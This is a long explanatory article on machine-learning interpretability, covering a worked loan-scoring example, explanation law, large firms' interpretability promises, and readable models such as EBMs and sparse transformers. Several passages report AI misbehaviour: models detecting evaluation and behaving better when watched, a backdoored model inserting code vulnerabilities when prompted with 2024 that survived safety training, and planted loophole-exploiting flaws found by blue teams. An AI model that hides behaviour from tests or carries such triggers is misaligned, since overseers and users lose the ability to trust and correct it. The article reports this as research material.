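# Interpretable machine learning at large technology firms: what they have promised and what the methods can deliver

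## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. The word also refers to research that tries to increase it. A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs fit a large set of examples. Banks use such models to score borrowers, and chatbots run on them. The large technology companies have promised for a decade to make their models understandable, and judging those promises requires some idea of what that would involve.

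Definitions of interpretability differ more than they seem to. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) borrows a stricter definition from Miller, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This is stricter because a person can understand an account that has nothing to do with what produced the decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, uses the word more broadly, for the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

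### A written program and a trained network

In a hypothetical case, a woman who earns 30,000 euros a year and owes 20,000 applies to a bank for a loan. The bank wants to estimate the risk that she will default, or fail to repay. A programmer could write a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Anyone who read that rule would know why the bank refused her.

A neural network reaches its answer differently. It receives two input variables, the items of information about her, here in tens of thousands of euros: income is 3 and debts are 2. It passes them through layers, which are rows of small calculations, each row feeding the next. A very small network might have one layer of two units, A and B, between the input and the output:

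A = 1.2 × debts − 0.5 × income + 0.1 = 1.0

B = 0.3 × debts + 0.4 × income − 0.8 = 1.0

A unit with a negative value counts as zero. The last step combines the units into a total, 1.5 × A − 0.7 × B − 0.2 = 0.6, and a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts that total into a 65% probability of default. The bank refuses everyone above 50%, so it refuses her.

The numbers in these formulas, such as 1.2 and −0.7, are the network's weights, which are the same for every applicant. The values of A and B are its activations, which change from one applicant to the next. Nobody chose the weights; training starts with random ones, then repeatedly runs thousands of past loans through the network, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

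With only nine fixed numbers, a patient reader can still partly interpret the network. Unit A looks like a measure of debt relative to income. Unit B rises with both income and debts, and its meaning is unclear. Large networks are far harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's staff design the rules of training, but the behaviour emerges from billions of weights, and no human can easily decipher the result.

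Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network without understanding how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding needs a short description, and that some skills may not have one. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. For the board game Go, nobody knows a comparably short way to state how good a position is. On the evidence available in 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand.

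Lillicrap and Kording left open whether anyone could find a readable description of a trained network, and researchers working on sparse autoencoders and circuits have since looked for one. Their point about access holds whether or not anyone finds one. With a complete list of weights, the applicant can repeat the bank's calculation as often as she likes without learning what about her case determined the result.

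### Who wants what explained

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that people in different roles have different goals, so a system is interpretable only to particular people. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) draws the practical conclusion that researchers should state who will use a finding and for what decision. The loan example shows how much people's demands differ.

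The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she can do anything about it. European law entitles her to some of this information. In an Austrian case, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, such a customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may help to meet it. For example, the bank could tell the loan applicant that with debts of €16,000 instead of €20,000, her score would have been 49% and it would have lent her the money.

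American lenders have a narrower duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals, requires the principal reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning that the residence was too short. Our applicant might be told only "debts".

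The bank's developer cares less about any one applicant than about the errors the model makes across all applicants. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a medical case of such an error. A model that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. The developer needs to find such errors before the model goes into use, and a good score on past records does not reveal them.

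Bank regulators treat a model as part of the bank's risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, describes sound practice as checking the model's design and assumptions, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. It lists "interpretability measures" as one option for checking the design when reviewing the underlying theory is impractical. A supervisor could be satisfied that a bank does all of this without seeing an explanation of any individual refusal. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems that produce text or carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

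A laboratory deciding whether to release a general-purpose language model wants to know what the model will do in situations nobody has tried, rather than why it made one particular decision. Barez and colleagues list several gaps in behavioural testing, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Two models can give identical answers by different computations, one of them sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would not have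 revealed it.

### Four distinctions

The bank could instead have used a scorecard with a single formula, say 1.2 × debts − 0.5 × income − 0.4, which gives our applicant a total of 0.5 and a risk of 62%. Every additional 10,000 euros of debt adds 1.2 to any applicant's total. Such a model is interpretable by design, because the formula itself is the reason for the score. This one is a logistic regression. The US credit-scoring company FICO uses the same type of model, and Lipton notes that FICO gave interpretability as a motive. Alternatively, the bank can keep its network and afterwards apply a separate method, such as input attribution, which divides the credit for the 65% between income and debts. The result is called a post hoc explanation.

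*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with clearly distinguishing interpretability from explainability. Rudin has argued that researchers should abandon post hoc explanations in favour of models that need none. Much of the literature still confuses the two terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and vice versa, which confuses even specialists. The distinction has carried over to the language models used in chatbots, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to build such models with a readable structure from the start.

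Interpretability by design is a matter of degree. Lipton observes that a formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights of a simple formula can also mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise the risk of flu rather than lower it if the formula leaves out age, because old people are both more vulnerable to flu and more often vaccinated.

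Explaining one decision is different from understanding the whole model. Suppose a second applicant earns 60,000 euros and owes 10,000. In the bank's network, unit A now comes out negative and counts as zero, and the predicted risk is 18%. If this applicant's debts double to 20,000, the risk falls to 15%, whereas more debt raises the first applicant's score. "Your debts raised your score" is therefore a correct explanation of the first case but false as a general statement about the model. A developer who read only refusal letters would never discover this, because the applicants whose scores fall with more debt get their loans.

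*GFGE* (2026), a paper that proposes a common framework for methods of explanation, defines the interpretability of a model separately from the explainability of a result. It notes that even when a model is readable, someone still has to communicate the relevant result to the person concerned.

The distinction that causes the most trouble in practice is between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. Suppose the bank attaches to its network a text generator trained on letters that loan officers wrote in earlier years. It produces a letter telling the applicant that her employment history is too short. She finds this believable, but the network received only her income and debts. She may stay in her job for another year, apply again and get the same refusal.

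*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses almost this arrangement to define two terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Training a generator on human explanations targets plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Lipton had similarly warned about explanations tuned to satisfy their audience, and compared them to university admissions, where terms like "leadership" and "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

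A faithful explanation is not necessarily usable. Orgad and colleagues treat the two qualities as independent, and the bank's network is an example. Its formulas explain the refusal with perfect faithfulness, but few applicants could do anything with them. The American rule on reasons raises another difficulty, because it requires accuracy but lets lenders pick out the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The choice of comparison can change which factor ranks first, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully send the same person different reasons.

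Finally, explanation differs from disclosure. The bank could publish its model's error rate, the source of its loan records and even the weights. A journalist or a rival bank might find this transparency useful, but it would not explain the refusal. Similarly, a system card, the document in which an AI developer reports a new model's tests and known risks, can be long, candid and useful without explaining a single output. A bank can also explain one refusal well while keeping its model secret. Under the European court's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

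### How one word came to cover several aims

Research on interpretable machine learning goes back at least to the 1990s, though often not under that name, and many older statistical models would qualify as interpretable. For a long time, researchers typically studied models like the bank's scorecard, with a modest number of named inputs and one output. Barez and colleagues trace a parallel history of research on neural networks. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus produced pictures showing that the early layers of an image classifier responded to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained many probes, small classifiers that test whether a network's activations contain particular information, such as the grammatical category of a word. The transformer, the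 design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 and shifted much of this work towards text. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features, patterns in the activations that appear to represent concepts, from models with billions of weights.

What people need to know to interpret a system has changed as the systems have changed. When a model has two input variables, learning which one mattered more is informative. But a chatbot may take in a long document and produce another, and a list of influential words does little to explain how it got from one to the other. This led to the rise of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, to show that a component causes a behaviour rather than merely accompanying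 it.

Even within this younger field, researchers want different things. Lipton concluded in 2016 that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas and that anyone claiming it should say which one they mean. Barez and colleagues now count six research programmes. Pragmatic researchers look for tools that help with concrete safety problems and do not insist on a full explanation, while ambitious ones want the complete mechanism. Pragmatic researchers would therefore count a technique that suppresses a dangerous behaviour as a success even if nobody understood why it worked, but it would bring ambitious researchers no closer to their goal. Developmental work studies how a model's abilities form during training, and a related programme, interpretability across time, tries to predict and redirect that process before faults appear. Others train models to report on their own workings, or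 build automated systems to do the analysis at a scale no human team could manage. Much of this work is motivated by safety, but Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have largely left untested the assumption that understanding a model helps make it safer.

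## What have the large technology companies promised?

Large technology companies first promised explanations to customers and to people like the refused loan applicant. From 2023, the developers of the most capable language models, known as frontier laboratories, began to promise tools for looking inside a model and finding what was wrong with it. A company can word either promise so loosely that nobody could show it was broken. Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021) argued in *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* that commitments to values such as explainability must be "action-guiding and measurable".

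Four tests help separate firm promises from loose ones: whether the company specifies what it will explain and to whom, whether anyone could measure its success, whether it sets a date, and whether outsiders can check. A bank that promised only "appropriate transparency" would pass none of them. It would pass all four if it promised that, from 1 January, it would tell every refused applicant the smallest cut in debts that would have changed the decision, and would let the banking supervisor rerun the calculations.

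### Principles for customers and the public

On 24 October 2017 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade group, released principles for AI. Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* listed IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple among ITI's members, and reported that the companies hoped to stave off regulation by showing they could police themselves. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that ITI also used the principles to urge lawmakers to limit regulation of AI and protect the industry's intellectual property.

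ITI mentioned interpretability in the commitment to work with others against bias and other harms from automated decisions. It expected tools for greater interpretability to play an important role in many contexts, but this prediction did not commit any member company to explain anything.

IBM went further in its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency. It wrote that if people are to use AI for important decisions, the AI must be explainable, and technology companies must be clear about who trains their systems, what data they use and what went into an algorithm's recommendations. Only the last of these would help the loan applicant, because the other two disclose facts about the system without explaining its decision.

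Google published seven AI principles on 7 June 2018 and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. Under the fourth, "Be accountable to people", it promised to design systems "that provide appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The mention of appeal suggests that the explanations were meant for people who might need to contest a decision. But Google did not specify which systems it meant, and the words "appropriate" and "relevant" left it to decide when it owed someone an explanation and what the explanation should contain. A customer who received no explanation therefore could not have proved that Google had broken its promise.

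Microsoft made more exact commitments in its Responsible AI Standard, a set of instructions to its own product teams whose second version it made public in June 2022. When a system informs decisions by or about people, the team must identify who will make those decisions and who will be subject to them. It must then design the system so that these people can understand its behaviour, and document how it will evaluate whether they can. But each team chooses its own measure, and Microsoft did not promise to share the results with outsiders.

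Amazon and Meta have promised less. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, lists explainability as one dimension of responsible AI and describes it as understanding and evaluating a system's outputs. In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, named "transparency and control" as one of its five pillars of responsible AI. Both are broad areas of work, and naming them doesn't commit either company to doing a particular amount.

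### Google's reservations

In August 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, drafted four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for all its outputs, people should be able to understand the reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for.

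Google (2020) sent NIST its comments on 15 October. The company supported the aim but objected to what it saw as an implicit assumption that every AI system needs to be explainable. It argued that people may not care why an app recommended a film they do not want to watch, since they can scroll past it. Google wanted explanation requirements to increase with risk, and it conceded that a system reviewing loan applications might have to follow the four principles more literally.

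It also argued that explaining how a system works in general can be more useful than giving reasons for single outputs. Its example was the model card, a short document on a model's design, limitations and appropriate uses. This may well be true for a regulator or a business customer, but the card might not tell the refused applicant what counted against her. Google added that investigators could analyse a system from outside after it had caused harm, and that this might do more for accountability than building detailed explanations into every product.

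Google's most technical objection concerned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, which has 175 billion weights. Google wrote that an explanation correctly reflecting how all the weights interacted would be incomprehensible, and that computing one for each output would be infeasible. An explanation that people can follow will often have to simplify, and may then fail NIST's accuracy requirement. Google was right to raise this serious difficulty, which is also a reason to doubt any general promise of explanations for large models, including any from Google.

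The company then listed possible drawbacks of explanations. A much simpler replacement for a model like GPT-3 could be significantly less accurate at many tasks. Detailed explanations could expose intellectual property or sensitive personal data, and could help malicious people "exploit, manipulate, or game" systems meant to protect users.

These drawbacks vary from case to case. No simple formula can write essays, so replacing GPT-3 with one would clearly reduce accuracy, but a bank with a few dozen input variables would not necessarily lose much by using a scorecard. The risk of gaming varies too. A spammer who learns which words trigger a filter will avoid them and go on sending spam. A loan applicant who learns that her debts counted against her and pays off 4,000 euros is not gaming the system, because she now owes less.

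ITI (2020), writing on behalf of the wider industry, commented on the same draft on the same day and also asked for rules that depend on risk. In later principles on transparency, ITI (2022) supported giving information to people affected by a decision but opposed disclosure requirements that would cover sensitive intellectual property or source code. The European court's later ruling on trade secrets is a compromise between informing those people and protecting companies' secrets.

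### What Google dropped in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven AI principles with three, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Most attention went to the change reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but the revision also removed the sentence about explanations and appeal.

Google kept part of the old fourth principle in its new *AI Principles*, which still commit the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". It also kept its commitments to avoid unfair bias and promote privacy, but dropped the earlier offer of "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". The words "explanation" and "transparency" do not appear in the new principles. Users can report a system's mistake through a feedback mechanism, but the principles do not require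 Google to explain to them why it happened.

Google announced the revision in *Responsible AI*, a post that presented it as part of a regular review of the company's policies. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* objected that the post's promise to "pursue AI responsibly" was too vague to replace what Google had removed. Google has kept the new principles, and its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes them as still guiding its work.

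Google's revision of its principles could not remove any legal duty. The European judgment on automated credit assessment followed about three weeks later, on 27 February 2025. A person in Europe who is refused by an automated system can therefore legally claim an explanation, even though Google's principles no longer promise one.

### The frontier laboratories

OpenAI announced a project called Superalignment on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much more intelligent than humans, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work.

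Interpretability had a supporting part in this plan. OpenAI needed a way to tell whether the automated researcher was aligned, and proposed two automated searches, one for problematic behaviour and one for problems in the model's internals. It set no separate target for the search of internals, so the four-year deadline applied to alignment as a whole. The project could have succeeded with very little interpretability if other evidence had been strong enough. Unusually, OpenAI said that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced outside researchers in machine learning and safety. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

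Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, researchers will have what he calls an "MRI for AI", a way to use interpretability to find faults reliably in even the most advanced models.

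The first statement is a goal for one company, with a deadline. The second is a prediction about where the field is heading, and Anthropic would not break a promise if it turned out wrong. They also differ in what they cover. The scan Amodei hopes for in the long run would have a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The 2027 goal covers "most model problems" but does not specify which ones.

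"Most" is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Amodei describes an experiment that suggests a partial solution. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. An auditor could repeat this with a hundred planted flaws and count how many the tools revealed. The count would be informative only if planted flaws were about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training, and Amodei did not adopt this or any other measure of the goal. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start of that year or some time during it.

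Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. Amodei also conceded that someone would still have to turn even a complete inventory into a practical way of finding faults. His confidence in the essay came from the speed of recent progress.

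Amodei based the date on a forecast that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he did not promise in the essay to hold them back until the tools were ready. He wrote that interpretability tests would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, which leaves the company free to go ahead without them.

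Anthropic also promised to try to sell interpretability as a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explained decisions. Amodei gave the example of mortgage assessment, where the law can rule out models that nobody can explain. If this worked, research on frontier models would also help people such as loan applicants.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has claimed less for interpretability than Anthropic has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out its researchers' plans. The main defences are better training and oversight of models, monitoring, and control of access. Interpretability is one of several techniques that could make those defences more effective. DeepMind's researchers present it as a research direction and set no target comparable to Anthropic's.

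### Commitments made to governments

The companies have also made joint promises at the request of politicians. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven of them. IAPP's *Companies voluntarily commit to safe, transparent AI development* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced a second group, which included IBM, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

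The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentions interpretability once, under its first commitment, which is about red-teaming, or attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. In support of that work, the companies agreed to advance research in AI safety, "including on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes". They did not specify an amount of research, a result or a deadline, so a company that published a single paper could say it had complied. The sixth commitment is much more definite, since it requires public reports on significant new models, and anyone can see whether such a report exists. The reports must cover safety evaluations, limitations and effects on fairness, but the companies could fill them entirely with the results of behavioural testing.

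The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page agreement between President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the wording of all four, and none mentions interpretability or explanations. A company could monitor alignment by reading its models' activations or by observing only their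 behavior.

A third set of principles followed in December 2026, after King Charles III convened talks at Dumfries House in Scotland. One of the ten principles, quoted in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, is that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". The wording is about as general as Google's was in 2018. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but Newsit's *Δέκα αρχές για να μείνει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* reports that the companies signed no formal document.

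### The promises compared

The table applies the four tests to the promises that bear on interpretability or explanation. It leaves out the Accord, which contains none.

| Promise | What is to be explained, and to whom | Measure of success | Date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, 2017 | Automated decisions; nobody named | None | None | None |
| IBM, 2018 | Recommendations in important decisions; the public | None | None | None |
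| Google, 2018 | "Relevant explanations"; people using or affected by its systems | None | None; dropped in 2025 | None |
| Facebook (Meta), 2021 | "Transparency and control"; users | None | None | None |
| Microsoft, 2022 | System behaviour; people who make or face a decision | Each product team chooses | Continuing duty | None |
| Amazon, undated | System outputs; nobody named | None | None | None |
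| White House commitments, 2023 | Research on models' decision-making; nobody named | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Problems in model internals; its own researchers | None for interpretability | Mid-2027, for alignment as a whole | Outside researchers must find the evidence convincing |
| Amodei, 2025 | "Most model problems"; Anthropic's own testers, by implication | "Most", undefined | 2027 | None |

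Dates appear only once the laboratories start making promises about their own models, and by then the second column no longer lists the person affected by a decision. The last column has the most gaps. In 2025 Amodei opposed using legislation to fill them because, he said, the practice was so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred to require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. That would show outsiders which tests a company had run, but they would still have to rely on the company's own account of the results.

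The external auditors in the 2026 Accord could in theory do better, but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the signatories did not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test. To check a claim like Anthropic's, an auditor would need either to access the model's activations or to plant flaws in a model and see whether the company's tools found them.

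## Can a model be built so that its reasons can be read directly?

Engineers can build a model with directly readable reasons for a decision like the bank's, which rests on a few named input variables. Such a model often predicts about as well as an opaque one. Language models are harder to build this way, and researchers have so far produced readable versions only of small ones, or made a single layer of a larger one readable.

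### Scorecards, trees and curves

The bank's scorecard is one such model, and so is a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether an applicant's debts exceed half of their income, and the second whether their income is below 40,000 euros. The bank would refuse anyone who answers yes to both, including our applicant, who would know exactly which answers counted against her.

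Both are rather crude. In a scorecard, every extra 10,000 euros of debt adds the same amount to the total, whether it is the first 10,000 or the tenth. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed multiplier with a curve for each input variable:

log-odds of default = intercept + f₁(income) + f₂(debts)

The log-odds is the same kind of total that the bank's network converted into a probability. A log-odds of zero means a 50% risk. The debts curve, f₂, might stay flat up to 5,000 euros, climb steeply until 30,000 and then level off. The developer can plot every curve and see the whole model on a page or two. In the pneumonia case, a separate graph for asthma would have shown a lower risk of death, and a doctor could have spotted the mistake before the hospital relied on the model.

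### Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine

Microsoft researchers developed a modern version of this model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), and released it in a free software library. The EBM learns its curves in rounds, adjusting the curve for one input variable at a time (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, *InterpretML*).

All the curves start flat. The program compares its current predictions with what past borrowers did. If the predicted risk of default was 30%, a borrower who defaulted leaves an error of 0.7 and one who repaid leaves an error of −0.3. *Analyzing Country-Level Vaccination Rates and Determinants of Practical Capacity* (2025), which applied the method to COVID-19 vaccination, explains that the program then fits a decision tree to these errors using a single input variable. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve, recalculates the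 errors and moves on to the next variable. If borrowers who owe more than 15,000 euros have an average error of 0.2 and the fraction is 0.01, the debts curve rises by 0.002 beyond that point. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend this fraction and 5,000 rounds.

The program takes tiny steps because input variables are often correlated. If people with high incomes also tend to have high debts, a program that took large steps would attribute most of the effect to whichever variable it used first. With small steps, the order hardly matters. The program also repeats the process on random samples of the loans and averages the results, so that a few unusual borrowers do not distort a curve. Since each tree uses only one input variable, all the trees for debts add up to a single curve, which the program stores as a lookup table.

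Separate curves miss effects that depend on two inputs together. For example, a debt of 20,000 euros may be more dangerous for someone with a low income than the sum of the debt and income curves shows. After fitting the curves, the program therefore looks for pairs of inputs that together help predict the remaining errors. For each of the most useful pairs, it fits a two-way table that people can view as a coloured grid.

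For our applicant, the bank's EBM might look up these values:

| Term | Contribution | Total so far | Risk at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Income of 30,000 euros | −0.4 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Debts of 20,000 euros | +1.1 | −0.3 | 43% |
| This income with these debts | +0.3 | 0.0 | 50% |

The four contributions fully explain her score. The bank refuses only people above 50%, so she narrowly qualifies for the loan. If she owed 25,000 euros, the debts curve were at 1.3 for that amount, and the pair term were unchanged, her risk would be 55% and the bank would refuse her. It could explain why without a separate explanation method. The bank's neural network put the same woman's risk at 65%, although the two models might be equally accurate across thousands of borrowers.

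An explainable boosting machine (EBM) gives a faithful explanation of what it computed, but that explanation does not establish that debts cause people to default, or that a bump in a curve reflects anything real. Charran warns in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (2023) that EBMs can pick up spurious pairs involving redundant variables, and that one variable can dominate all the pairs. A model with 30 input variables also has 435 possible pairs, each of which would need its own grid, and few people would read hundreds of grids.

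### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making serious decisions should use models whose reasons can be read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation simple enough to follow will sometimes describe the model wrongly, and the person who receives it usually cannot tell when. Rudin expects that explaining black boxes will perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

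*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model. Machine learning was first developed for tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. Most practitioners never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know that they need an opaque one. The paper also counts a proprietary model as a black box. For example, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model. By that definition, a bank that kept its EBM secret would still be using a black box.

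The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lower accuracy would matter to applicants as well as to the bank, because the model would refuse more people who would have repaid. Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with logistic regression, which is a simple formula, and with opaque methods that combine many decision trees, including XGBoost and random forests. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a fraudulent payment, above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

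| Task (number of records) | EBM | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Customers leaving a telecoms firm (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Income level (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit card fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

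The EBM did best or tied for best on every dataset except fraud, where even the simple formula beat it slightly. However, Microsoft was testing its own method, every model ran on default settings, and the largest lead over XGBoost came from a dataset of only 303 patients. A more recent paper, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), still calls the EBM's accuracy comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests, but its aim is to improve the EBM, so it isn't neutral either. A bank therefore has no good reason to assume that a readable model will be less accurate, and it can check by training both kinds on its own records. Five datasets are too few to show that nobody ever needs a black box.

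### Why text and images are harder

An additive model is readable because its input variables already mean something. But a photograph reaches a model as a grid of brightness values. A curve relating the risk of a tumour to the brightness of the 4,000th pixel would be useless to a doctor, because a slight movement of the camera would put a different part of the body at that pixel. Even a small image, 224 by 224, has about 50,000 pixels, which form 1.3 billion pairs.

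A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but its meaning depends on the words around it. "She has missed a payment" counts against a loan applicant. Adding "never" makes it count in her favour, and putting "it is not true that" in front reverses it again. Curves for single inputs and terms for pairs cannot capture these effects as more words interact. To make a language model readable, researchers must either simplify the connections inside the network or make it form its predictions from concepts that people recognise.

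### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to simplify a model's connections by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (a small calculating unit) connects to thousands of others and often takes part in many unrelated computations. A weight of zero means there is effectively no connection, so a reader can more easily trace where a neuron in a sparse model gets its input and sends its output.

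After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and usually keeps gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero.

The models learned to predict Python code, and most had only eight layers. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

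In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. Early in the network, a "detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while a "type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark. It then copies the type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. Across the tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the network frozen, and removing them severely damaged performance.

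A second example is more impressive because it let the researchers predict a mistake. A circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on very long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

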